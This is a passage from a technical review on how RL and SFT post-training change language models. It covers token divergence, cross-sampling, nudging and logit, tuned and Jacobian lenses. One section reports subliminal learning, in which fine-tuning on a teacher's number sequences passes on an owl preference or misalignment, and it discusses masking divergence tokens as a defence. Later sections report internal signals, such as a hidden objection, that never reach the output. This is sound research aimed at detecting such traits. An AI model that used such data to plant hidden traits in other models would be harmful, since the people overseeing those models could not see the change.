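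*Sparse but Critical* supports part of this claim. Positions with low divergence mostly had low entropy, and SimpleRL's divergent positions were concentrated where the base model had been uncertain. But DAPO's divergent positions covered a wide range of entropy, and at many of them reinforcement learning overrode a clear preference in the base model.

Wang and colleagues also used DAPO, so the training recipe can't explain the disagreement. The more likely reason is that they tracked changes in entropy, which can stay the same when the model's preferred token changes. For example, if the base model gives "So" a probability of 0.95 and "But" 0.05, and the trained model reverses these probabilities, the entropy is 0.20 nats in both models. A study of entropy changes would classify this position as stable, even though the JS divergence is 0.49 nats out of a maximum of 0.69.

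The 86.67% overlap also leaves more room for change than it seems to, because the other 13.33% of the top fifth is 2.7% of all positions. That is more than the share SimpleRL noticeably changed in the 32B model. But many of these positions may be near the cut-off, where a small change in entropy can move them across it.

The training experiment also doesn't show that confident predictions stay the same. All positions share the same weights, so updates computed at the forks can change predictions anywhere. Replaying responses from the model trained only on forks would show how often confident predictions change.

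The clip settings help explain how training overrides a confident prediction. When the base model is confident, every alternative token has a low probability, and the upper clip limits how much training can raise the probability of such tokens. With the looser clip, more of the divergent positions had low base entropy, and the trained model stayed less certain at them. With the tighter clip, the divergent positions were mostly ones where the base model had been uncertain. Rare tokens are still sampled during training, because each step for these 7B models used 8,192 responses. If every response contained one similar decision, an alternative with a probability of 1% would come up about 80 times per step.

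The Qwen Pilot Team also used divergence to direct training. When they gave extra weight to tokens whose predictions had recently changed a lot, the average score on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving extra weight to tokens whose predictions had changed little raised it almost as much, to 44.9%, so the experiment is weak evidence that recent divergence identifies the tokens most worth training.

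### What changes at a divergent position

At about 30% of divergent positions, the RLVR model's top token was already the base model's top token, so only the confidence had changed. At most of the others, the new top token had ranked second or third in the base model. For SimpleRL, the two models' sets of top candidates overlapped by more than 80% on average when each set had at least two tokens. The overlap was slightly lower for DAPO.

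The rank classes would thus miss most of the changes that the divergence detects. In the SimpleRL model, fewer than 2% of positions changed noticeably, and the new top token came from outside the base model's top three at fewer than 10% of these divergent positions. Fewer than 0.2% of all positions are therefore both divergent and shifted.

The team concludes that RLVR selects among options the base model already has and seldom adds new ones. This describes single tokens fairly, but the base model may still have been unlikely to write the whole solution. If a solution depends on 50 choices and the base model gives each a probability of 0.2, the chance that it makes all 50 is about $10^{-35}$. The base model could reach a correct answer in other ways, as it did in 8.2% of its attempts, but it would practically never produce this particular solution.

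The rare promotions of unlikely tokens may also matter. They were more common under DAPO, which also improved accuracy far more. The team suggests a connection, but the comparison can't establish one because it involves two models that differ in several ways.

The tokens at divergent positions included common function words, reasoning terms and some fragments of equations, while numerals and operators were most common where divergence was low. But ranking tokens by how often they appear at divergent positions favors words that are common everywhere. If "the" occurs 400 times and diverges 12 times, while "Alternatively" occurs ten times and diverges eight times, "the" ranks higher even though it diverges only 3% of the time.

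The team's real data for "the" follow this pattern. Where "the" diverges, the alternative might have been "we" or "each", which would have led to a different next step. Finding decision points therefore requires computing the divergence in context, because a list of likely words would flag hundreds of positions that aren't decision points.

### Does SFT change more than reinforcement learning?

The Qwen Pilot Team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on 42,000 examples from a collection of DeepSeek R1 responses. The resulting changes were much less sparse. Divergence was highest near the start but stayed elevated throughout the response. At divergent positions, the SFT model more often chose tokens outside the base model's top three, and its predictions were much more certain than the base model's.

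*The Imitation Game* reports a similar contrast in base ranks. It trained models on reasoning problems derived from computer programs, with SFT and with GRPO:

| | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The SFT row is close to the result for Llama-2's chat tuning, which left 77.7% of positions unshifted. GRPO changed the model less than SFT did but improved its performance more. Qwen3-4B's average score on mathematics tests rose by 4.8 points after GRPO and by 0.8 after SFT.

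The training data probably explain much of the gap. In GRPO, the model learns from responses it wrote itself, so it could already produce every token in them. SFT examples have no such limit. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1 has to change its predictions wherever R1 reasons differently. SFT on the base model's own correct answers would be a fairer comparison. If the changes were then as sparse as under RLVR, the gap would be due more to who wrote the training text than to the training method.

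In *The Imitation Game*, SFT also ran for more steps than GRPO (about 1,500 versus 190), with a learning rate five times as high. GRPO had a small KL penalty. The starting models were already instruction-tuned or distilled from a reasoning model, so the percentages don't describe what either method does to a base model.

The Qwen Pilot Team controlled for some of this in a separate comparison of weights, using the same number of examples and steps for both methods. SFT still changed the weights 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-32B, and almost seven times as much in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although the steps may have differed in size.

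The replayed text also differs between the two trained models, because *Sparse but Critical* replays each model's own responses. The base model reads R1-style reasoning in one case and something closer to its own style in the other, so the results don't show how the two trained models would differ in the same context. *The Imitation Game* takes the trained model's greedy choice at each position of an "input text", but doesn't specify whether the trained model wrote that text. If both rows of its table come from one fixed set of solutions, they measure something different from the JS results.

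*The Imitation Game* also compares the words that shifted. After SFT they included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", and after GRPO they included "count", "sum" and "operation". The paper concludes that SFT partly taught the style of the training problems, while GRPO adjusted the reasoning itself. The example of "the" is a reason for caution, because a shifted "sum" may be a step in a calculation or may just replace "total".

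### Sentence beginnings

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* looked at where in a sentence smaller models disagree with a larger reasoning model. It ran greedy responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by SFT on R1's outputs, through three models with 1.5 billion parameters: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model. A position counted as a disagreement if the smaller model's top token differed from the token in the response.

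The base and instruction-tuned models' rate of disagreement with the reasoning model dropped to around 0.2 as the response went on, then rose and stayed around 0.3. But the disagreement rate between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model fell and stayed low. A long context evidently doesn't help a non-reasoning model predict a reasoning model's text the way it helps a base model predict a chat answer.

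Within sentences, the disagreement rate fell from about 0.4 at the first token to 0.15 a few tokens later. The most frequent disagreements included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". Words like these often open a sentence, and they determine whether the solution continues, expresses doubt or switches to another approach. Once the sentence has begun, a much smaller model can often predict how it continues. Disagreement doesn't fade over the response because every new sentence brings another decision.

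The large model has about twenty times as many parameters as the others, so some of the disagreement could come from size instead of training. But size alone can't account for the higher rates, because the small reasoning model is as small as the other two and disagreed with the large one at a consistently low rate over the whole response. Its disagreements were also concentrated at the beginnings of sentences, though. That part of the pattern may come less from differences in training than from the text itself, because the start of a sentence in this kind of reasoning is hard for any model to predict.

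The SFT model in *Sparse but Critical* nearly provides the comparison missing here. It also learned from R1's responses, and the team compared it with its own base model, which is the same size. The divergence stayed elevated throughout its responses, which suggests that the lasting disagreement comes mainly from learning R1's way of reasoning. The team didn't sort the positions by their place in the sentence. Doing so would show whether the divergence also peaks at sentence beginnings when the two models are the same size.

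## Swapping tokens to test which positions matter

Replay shows where two models' predictions differ, but not which differences affect the outcome. To find out, researchers swap tokens while a model is writing, or leave chosen tokens out of its training, and measure what changes.

### Divergent and causally important positions

A position is causally important if the choice of token there affects the result, such as whether the final answer is correct. A divergent position need not be. Let $V_t(v)$ be the probability of a correct answer if the token at position $t$ is $v$ and a given model writes the rest. If we draw this one token from the post-trained model's distribution $P_t$ instead of the base model's $Q_t$, the probability of a correct answer changes by

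$$\Delta_t = \sum_v \big(P_t(v) - Q_t(v)\big)\,V_t(v)$$

In the earlier example, training reverses two words' probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a JS divergence of 0.49 nats. If the words are "So" and "Thus", and the model succeeds equally often after either, $\Delta_t$ is zero. If the second word is instead "But", and the model succeeds 60% of the time after it because it checks its work, compared with 40% after "So", the same reversal raises the success rate by 18 percentage points with the same divergence.

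Small divergences can matter if there are many of them. Suppose a calculation has 40 steps, and the base model has a 3% chance of writing the wrong sign at each one. If training reduces this to 0.5%, the JS divergence at each step is only about 0.005 nats, but the chance of completing all 40 steps without a sign error rises from 30% to 82%.

Even sparse differences can make two responses diverge. If two models had an independent 2% chance of choosing differently at each position, the chance that they agreed on all 1,000 tokens would be $0.98^{1000}$, or about 2 in a billion. On average, the first difference would come at position 50, so we can't tell which differences mattered by comparing the finished responses.

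### Cross-sampling

*Sparse but Critical* tests this by mixing the two models during generation, a method it calls cross-sampling. A primary model writes the response and the other model supplies some of the tokens:

1. Give both models the prompt and the text so far, and compute the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, draw the next token from the other model. Otherwise, draw it from the primary model.
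3. Append the token and repeat. Once the other model has supplied $k$ tokens, the primary model finishes the response alone.

Repeating this with increasing budgets $k$ gives a curve of accuracy against the number of swaps. In the forward direction, the base model is primary and the RLVR model supplies tokens. The reverse direction switches these roles. The supplied token is often the one the primary model would have produced anyway, so the counts below include only swaps that changed the token. For example, in the forward test on AIME 2024, SimpleRL supplied 75 tokens per response, 38 of which differed from the base model's.

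| Test and RLVR model | Direction | Changed tokens per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
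| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% | under 4% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model SimpleRL's accuracy, or to make SimpleRL lose it. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so the gain seems to depend on many decisions throughout the response.

Part of the forward result follows from the method. With a threshold of zero, every token at which the models differ at all would come from the RLVR model, and the mixture would simply be that model. What the experiment adds is how few swaps are needed. The Qwen Pilot Team also proves a bound for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence from the primary model to the other one:

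$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\text{other}}) \le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of tokens that the primary model writes itself. With the SimpleRL test's threshold of 0.03 and about 900 such tokens, the bound is 27 nats, which is far too loose to predict that accuracy will recover. Accuracy did recover, which suggests that the many small divergences below the threshold contributed little to this gain.

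The reverse results are harder to interpret. On AIME 2025, the mixture did worse than the base model alone, which scored 5.3%. Mixing can therefore lower accuracy by itself, perhaps because neither model normally continues such text. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this rather than from the loss of good token choices.

### Controls for position and token

Showing that divergence picks out the right positions requires comparing it with other ways of choosing them. The team ran one such control, for DAPO on AIME 2024, by inserting the RLVR model's tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose only slowly. This rules out the idea that any few hundred tokens from the better model would be enough, but the control is easy to beat. DAPO left the predictions nearly unchanged at over 83% of positions, so most random swaps change almost nothing. If the 410 tokens DAPO supplied in the forward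 test went to random positions, fewer than 70 would fall where the models noticeably differ.

The team did not run a control that swapped tokens at positions where the base model's entropy is just as high but the divergence is low, so the experiment doesn't show whether divergence finds important positions better than entropy does. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares both criteria directly with a third, the difference in the two models' log-probabilities. Choosing positions by that difference worked best, followed by KL divergence and then the base model's entropy. Choosing by entropy selected more transition words such as "Thus", while the other two criteria selected more mathematical terms. Divergence therefore seems to carry information that entropy alone lacks.

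In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested whether any change of token at the right position would help, using MATH-500 with greedy decoding. Wherever the base model's top token differed from the RL-trained model's, they inserted either the RL-trained model's choice or a random token from the base model's top 20. The random tokens brought no improvement and often lowered accuracy. But a random choice from 20 candidates will often be a bad one, so this control is also easy to beat.

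The experiment's main result, that swapping in the RL-trained model's tokens exactly reproduces its accuracy, is true by construction. With greedy decoding, the base model writes the same token as the RL-trained model wherever their top choices agree, and the experiment substitutes the RL-trained model's token wherever they differ. The output is therefore identical to the RL-trained model's own response.

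Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoid this problem by letting the base model sample at random wherever the top choices agree. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems, with 16 responses to each:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
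| Same start, base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and its first word was "Alright" in every response. That word alone recovered a third of the gain. At later disagreements, a swap both stops the base model from sampling at random and brings in the RL model's preferred token. The third row of the table includes only the first effect. We can fairly safely attribute the 3.7-point difference between the third and fourth rows, about 40% of the gain, to the RL model's particular choices.

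This is the best control so far, since both conditions use the same rule to choose positions. Swapping also nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens for the base model to 6,217 for the mixed responses, close to the RL model's 6,504, although the base model still wrote 96% of the mixed text. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", but these did not produce the same benefit, so the RL model's choices depend on context in a way these rules don't capture.

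The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. Some of the changes from reinforcement learning at the remaining positions may therefore narrow the range of solutions without making a typical one much better.

### Nudging

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had earlier used token swaps as a low-compute substitute for post-training, with a small chat model guiding a large base model. They first replayed chat models' answers and counted the shifted positions as the ones changed by alignment. The base model was usually uncertain at these positions. Its top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included more than 80% of the shifted ones.

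This gives a rule that works without a tuned version of the large model. The base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, then the small model supplies one word and the base model continues. Other token-swapping methods, such as the one in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), require two models with the same vocabulary. Nudging passes whole words between the models, so it can combine models from different families.

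For the main tests, Fei and colleagues used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.4, which gave the best results. These are the average scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge:

| Large base model and small chat model | Base alone | Small chat model alone | Nudging | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
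| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Only about 10% of the tokens came from the small model, and most of those were formatting marks or phrases that introduce a step. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, Gemma's base model scored 6.7% and the small chat model scored 4.7%, but together they reached 86%.

The base models' low scores make the extra words seem to contribute more than they do. Gemma-2-27B solved only 6.7% of the GSM8K problems on its own, more because of how it responds to a bare instruction than because of its mathematical ability. In one example, Llama-2-70B answers a question about slices of apple with a wrong sum and then writes a new question. After the small model supplies the word "Great", Llama-2-70B works through the problem step by step and gets it right.

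The exact words may not matter much either. At shifted positions in GSM8K answers, the large OLMo chat model's top token was among the small chat model's top three only 38% of the time. Yet nudging scored 24.2% on GSM8K, compared with 14.1% for the large chat model. For these tasks, many different words can apparently get the base model to start reasoning.

The same kind of rule has since worked for reinforcement learning. Akgül and colleagues inserted the RL-trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2 nats, without checking whether the models disagreed. This changed between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It matched the RL-trained model's accuracy in one of four model pairs, came close in another and gave substantial gains in the other two. The design didn't guarantee this result, as it did when they replaced the token at every disagreement, because here the base model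 kept its own token wherever it was confident. But the rule misses cases where training overrides a confident prediction, which DAPO does fairly often.

### Divergence tokens in subliminal learning

Researchers can also test which positions matter during training. In SFT, they can mask chosen response tokens, just as developers usually mask the prompt.

This method has helped explain subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned the original model on up to 10,000 of these sequences, without the instruction. When they asked about animals, the share of answers that mentioned owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, though it varied widely between training runs.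 Training on numbers from a teacher with a malicious prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 29.5%.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the tokens that carry the trait by comparing teachers with different favorite animals. With greedy decoding, the teachers' number sequences were almost identical and differed only at a sparse set of tokens, which Schrodi and colleagues called divergence tokens. Masking these tokens largely suppressed the transfer of the trait, while training on them alone preserved it.

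Liu and colleagues give a possible reason. For each token $r_t$ of a response, they computed a preference gap, which is how much more probable the trait prompt makes the token than neutral prompts do:

$$g_t = \log P(r_t \mid \text{trait prompt}, r_{<t}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r_t \mid \text{neutral prompt } k, r_{<t})$$

They added up the absolute values of $g_t$ over each sequence. On average, the five largest accounted for 71% of the total in the malicious data and 67% in the owl data. The sequences were around 40 tokens long, so five tokens would account for about 13% if the gap were spread evenly. They did not mask these five tokens, so the evidence linking them to learning is indirect. Taking absolute values also counts tokens that point away from the trait.

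Weckbecker and colleagues tested divergence tokens on three more models, with three animals each. The tokens made up about 10% of the data. In most cases, they were the best guide to which tokens passed on the preference, ahead of methods that estimate each token's influence from gradients. They worked less well for OLMo.

Results from one of the gradient methods also suggest that many divergence tokens are unnecessary. In Qwen2.5-3B, the tokens the method ranked in the top 10% were enough to produce about the same preference for dogs as the whole dataset, although they included only a fifth of the divergence tokens. Other tests indicated that most of the method's success came from the divergence tokens it selected.

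Finding divergence tokens requires having teachers with different preferences to compare. Weckbecker and colleagues point out that this is a strong assumption, because someone who suspects a hidden trait may not know what it is and so can't choose suitable teachers.

### Swapped tokens that look interchangeable

*Sparse but Critical* found that most of the base model's tokens that removed the RLVR gain were plausible in context rather than obvious mistakes that the RLVR model had corrected. Many would mean the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced. Two such words can still lead a model to different continuations, because they appear in different contexts in its training text.

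Number sequences are a more extreme case. Nothing about a particular number suggests owls, and it is informative only when compared with what another teacher would have written. A person who reads the most divergent positions in a fine-tuned model's responses may therefore mistake a real cause for a trivial change of wording.

Cross-sampling measures the combined effect of all the swaps, so it doesn't show which swapped tokens caused the change. Swapping 29 tokens removed SimpleRL's gain on AIME 2024, but perhaps only five of those swaps caused the loss in a typical response, while the others replaced one harmless word with another.

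To test a single position, we can keep the text before it fixed, insert each of the two tokens in turn and let the same model complete the response many times. The difference in success rates estimates the difference in $V_t$ between the two tokens. If the success rate is around 25%, we need about 600 completions per token to estimate this difference with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Testing all 29 swaps in one response would take almost 35,000 completions.

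## Comparing the models layer by layer with the logit lens and its successors

A lens makes a model's intermediate vectors readable by translating each one into a ranked list of tokens. Replay and token swaps can't show how these vectors differ between two models, because both methods work on a model's output.

### Three lenses

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, usually a vector of several thousand numbers. Each layer adds an update to it:

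$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + u_\ell(h_{\ell,1}, \dots, h_{\ell,t})$$

The update can use information from earlier positions through attention. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size (normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, which the softmax function turns into the next-token distribution.

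The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies these last steps to an earlier vector:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the intermediate vector means the same as it does after the last layer. This is roughly true in late layers, because little is added after them, but often false in earlier ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives an example. The answer to the prompt is "red", and the model reaches it by way of the planet Mars. In the upper layers the logit lens shows "Mars" and then "red", but below layer 58 it shows only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

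The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the coordinates with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, so the lens predicts the answer from any early evidence of it. In the Mars example, it shows "red" from layer 38 onward and never ranks "Mars" first. Gurnee and colleagues found that $A_\ell$ does almost nothing in the earliest layers, so the improvement over the logit lens there comes from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

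Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures an effect instead of training a predictor. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final vectors would change if we changed each number in the intermediate vector slightly. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

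$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the logit lens. Its top tokens are the words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, now or later, in an average context. The J-lens assumes that this effect is roughly linear and similar across contexts. In the Mars example, it shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". It also fails in early layers, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

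Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept more reliably than the other two in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two. Through most of the network, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. They consider this an advantage because we can read the next token from the output anyway.

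### Why a derivative and a trained predictor give different readouts

A example with single numbers shows the difference between the tuned lens, which is fitted like a regression, and the J-lens, which uses derivatives. Suppose one number in the final vector equals $0.2h + 0.8c$, where $h$ is the number we are reading and $c$ is a number at another position. If $h$ and $c$ have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, a regression on $h$ alone gives a slope of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$, while the derivative with respect to $h$ is only 0.2. The slope is larger because it includes the part of $c$'s contribution that can be predicted from $h$.

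*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains the J-lens's advantage in a similar way. A regression includes the associations that later layers will compute from a concept, whereas a tiny change to the vector doesn't set off that further processing.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, seem at first to contradict this. They show that if the intermediate vectors follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear regression:

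$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

But their derivation treats the final vectors as a function $f$ of $h$ alone. In a transformer, the final vectors also depend on the vectors at other positions, which correspond to $c$ in the example, so the two slopes can differ even if everything is normally distributed.

The derivation still helps explain where the J-lens breaks down. Its two sources of error are the curvature of $f$ and the departure of real vectors from a normal distribution. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink in Qwen3-8B as the layer gets closer to the output, which fits the noisy readouts in early layers.

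They also found that a small fraction of position pairs contributes most of the average. In some of these pairs, the source and target are the same position or close neighbors, so the lens partly reflects the next few tokens. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives made it better at finding intermediate concepts.

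### Comparing two models at the same place

To compare a base model with its post-trained version, we feed both the same text, as in replay, and take the vectors at the same position and layer. A lens turns each vector into a ranked list of words with probabilities. We can then compute the JS divergence between the two full distributions, or choose a few words in advance and compare their ranks or probabilities. Repeating this across layers and positions gives a grid for each model, which can cover the user's message as well as the response.

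A grid has thousands of cells, so any summary involves choices. Gurnee and colleagues take a short list of words, compute their median rank over the middle and later layers at each token, and keep the best value from any token in the user's turn or in the response.

Taking the best rank in a passage favors long passages. If ranks were random in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a given word would be in the top 100 at one token in 1,500. With four words and a message of 60 tokens, the chance that at least one word ranked in the top 100 at some token would be about 15%. This makes it unsafe to compare a short user turn with a long response, but it doesn't bias a comparison of two models on the same message.

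A lens readout is also not a prediction of the next token. In Dalton's example from the work on addition in Olmo 3, the layer 23 readout just before the result in "6+8+1=15" gives "14" more probability than "15" in the base model and all three post-trained checkpoints. The 1 is a carry, so 14 is the sum before the carry, a plausible intermediate result that none of the models would necessarily write.

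### Can both models share one lens?

In the J-lens, $J_\ell$ depends on all the layers above $\ell$ in the model it was fitted on, and the readout uses that model's final normalization and unembedding. Post-training can change all of these, so when two models' readouts differ, the vectors may have changed, or the lens may fit one model better than the other.

Dalton tested part of this problem with a lens fitted on the Olmo 3 7B base model using 616 passages of text. Dalton applied the lens's matrix $J_\ell$ to the SFT, DPO and final RLVR checkpoints without refitting it, then decoded the result with each checkpoint's own output layer and, separately, with the base model's.

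The test used 30 places where a written solution adds a carry, as in "8 + 1 (carry) = 9". At each place the next token is known, so a lens that works should rank it fairly high. These are the median ranks at layer 23:

| Checkpoint | Before the carry, own output layer | Before the carry, base output layer | Before the result, own output layer | Before the result, base output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
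| SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Final (RLVR) | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The carry is still in the vectors after post-training and is easy to read with the base model's output layer. Someone who used each checkpoint's own output layer would wrongly conclude that post-training had erased it. A few tokens later, just before the result, both methods work well, so checking a lens at one kind of position isn't enough.

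The test doesn't include a lens refitted on each checkpoint, so we can't tell whether the DPO model's own $J_\ell$ would have worked with its output layer, or why the combination fails so badly before the carry. The medians also may not hold for ordinary text, because Dalton picked the 30 places for their strong influence on later predictions.

With the base model's output layer held fixed, the readouts changed most at layer 23, right before the carry, and more from SFT to DPO than from DPO to the final checkpoint. The raw vectors, which don't depend on any lens, changed most in the same places, so the pattern probably doesn't come only from the mismatch.

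Using one lens fitted on the base model, with the base model's output layer, for both models shows how far the vectors have moved, measured by the tokens the base model would predict from them. This can miss a change in how the later layers use the vectors. Fitting a separate lens to each model shows what each vector makes its own model likely to write, but part of any difference may come from how the lenses were fitted.

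It is reasonable to run both and rely mainly on words that appear in both outputs. Refitting need not take much compute, because 10 passages work almost as well as 1,000. The review reports fitting a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight GPUs, using four passages.

### Reactions that appear while the user is still talking

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model, with its base model. In one prompt, the user reports having taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and adds that "all my pain is gone". One version gives the dose as 1,000 mg, which is normal, and the other as 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. These are among the top tokens at the word "is", well before the user asks anything:

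| Dose | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | safely, safe, maximum | pain, now, feels |
| 8,000 mg | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING | pain, now, feels |

The post-trained model's readout already contains a judgment about the dose. The base model's readout reflects only the nearby words and doesn't change when the dose is an overdose. Yet the two models gave similar answers to the questions in these comparisons. The base model can evidently make the same assessment, but it doesn't show in the model's vectors this early.

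The team looked for the same pattern in three small sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Words looked for |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions a recent death while asking something practical | 9 | sorry, loss, grief, sympathy |
| The user describes a hazard without noticing it, such as sanding old paint without a mask | 10 | danger, unsafe, warning, toxic |
| The user asks the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet | 7 | the item the model later names |

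During the response, the words were at the top of the readout in both models. During the user's message, they were at or near the top in the post-trained model but generally much lower in the base model. In the third set, the post-trained model's eventual choice was therefore often readable while the model was still processing the instruction to keep it secret.

A poorly fitting lens could make the base model's vectors seem to contain less information than they do, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The lens produced sensible words from the base model in the Tylenol example, and it produced the expected words once the response had begun.

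Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training frees the positions in the user's message for other uses, since a chat model no longer has to predict what the user will write next. This is plausible because prompt masking removes the loss on the user's tokens, while the loss on the response still reaches the vectors at those positions through attention and can make them more useful for the answer. If this is right, post-trained models should be worse than their base models at predicting user messages, with the largest decline where the J-lens shows a reaction. Anyone with both models could check this by comparing how well they predict the same user messages.

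Most divergence profiles start at the first token of the response, so they can't show differences that arise during the user's turn. Extending them to that turn would help only partly. After "all my pain is", both models may well predict "gone", so the KL divergence could be near zero even though one model's vector contains a warning. The J-lens can pick up the warning because it includes effects on much later tokens.

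### Content that never reaches the output

In three further experiments, the post-trained model's readout contained words that had no visible counterpart in its response.

The first concerned role-play. The system prompt told the model to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, or the model continued one of 12 long conversations in which the assistant had gradually drifted out of character. In the post-trained model, "disclaimer" and "fictional" frequently ranked high at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. They didn't when the system prompt identified the assistant as Claude, and neither word ever ranked high in the base model on the same transcripts. The word "disclaimer" doesn't occur in any of the transcripts, so the model can't have copied it from the text.

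The second used Claude's own preferences. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. They then started its response with the option it had not chosen. The token "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after "Option A" or "Option B". It was much weaker in the base model, and when the response began with the preferred option, a false fact or an obviously wrong choice for a third person.

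When the option it had been given violated its preferences, the model argued for that option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. After the false facts and the wrong third-person choices, it argued for the given option only 3% of the time. A reader of the text would therefore see the model object to factual errors but not to violated preferences, although the readout shows a sign of conflict in both cases.

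The control with the preferred option makes it unlikely that "BUT" is only a sign of a balanced discussion to come, since such a discussion could follow either option. The comparison with the base model is harder to interpret because the team defined the preferences by Sonnet 4.5's answers, and the base model's preferences may differ. Its "BUT" could be weak because it has no objection to the option, rather than because it can't represent one.

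In the third experiment, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, and in both the forbidden concept almost always reached the top five of the readout at some point. The models differed in what else appeared there, over 40 concepts:

| Word in the top five at some token | Post-trained model | Base model |
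|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% |

Neither kind of word ever appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively read the words as a trace of the model monitoring its own thoughts. They add that they haven't shown that the failure causes the words, since the instruction alone might produce them. In their other experiments, telling a model that a concept was irrelevant kept the concept out of the readout much better than forbidding the thought, which suggests a test. If "damn" also appeared in trials where the concept stayed out, it could not be a reaction to failing.

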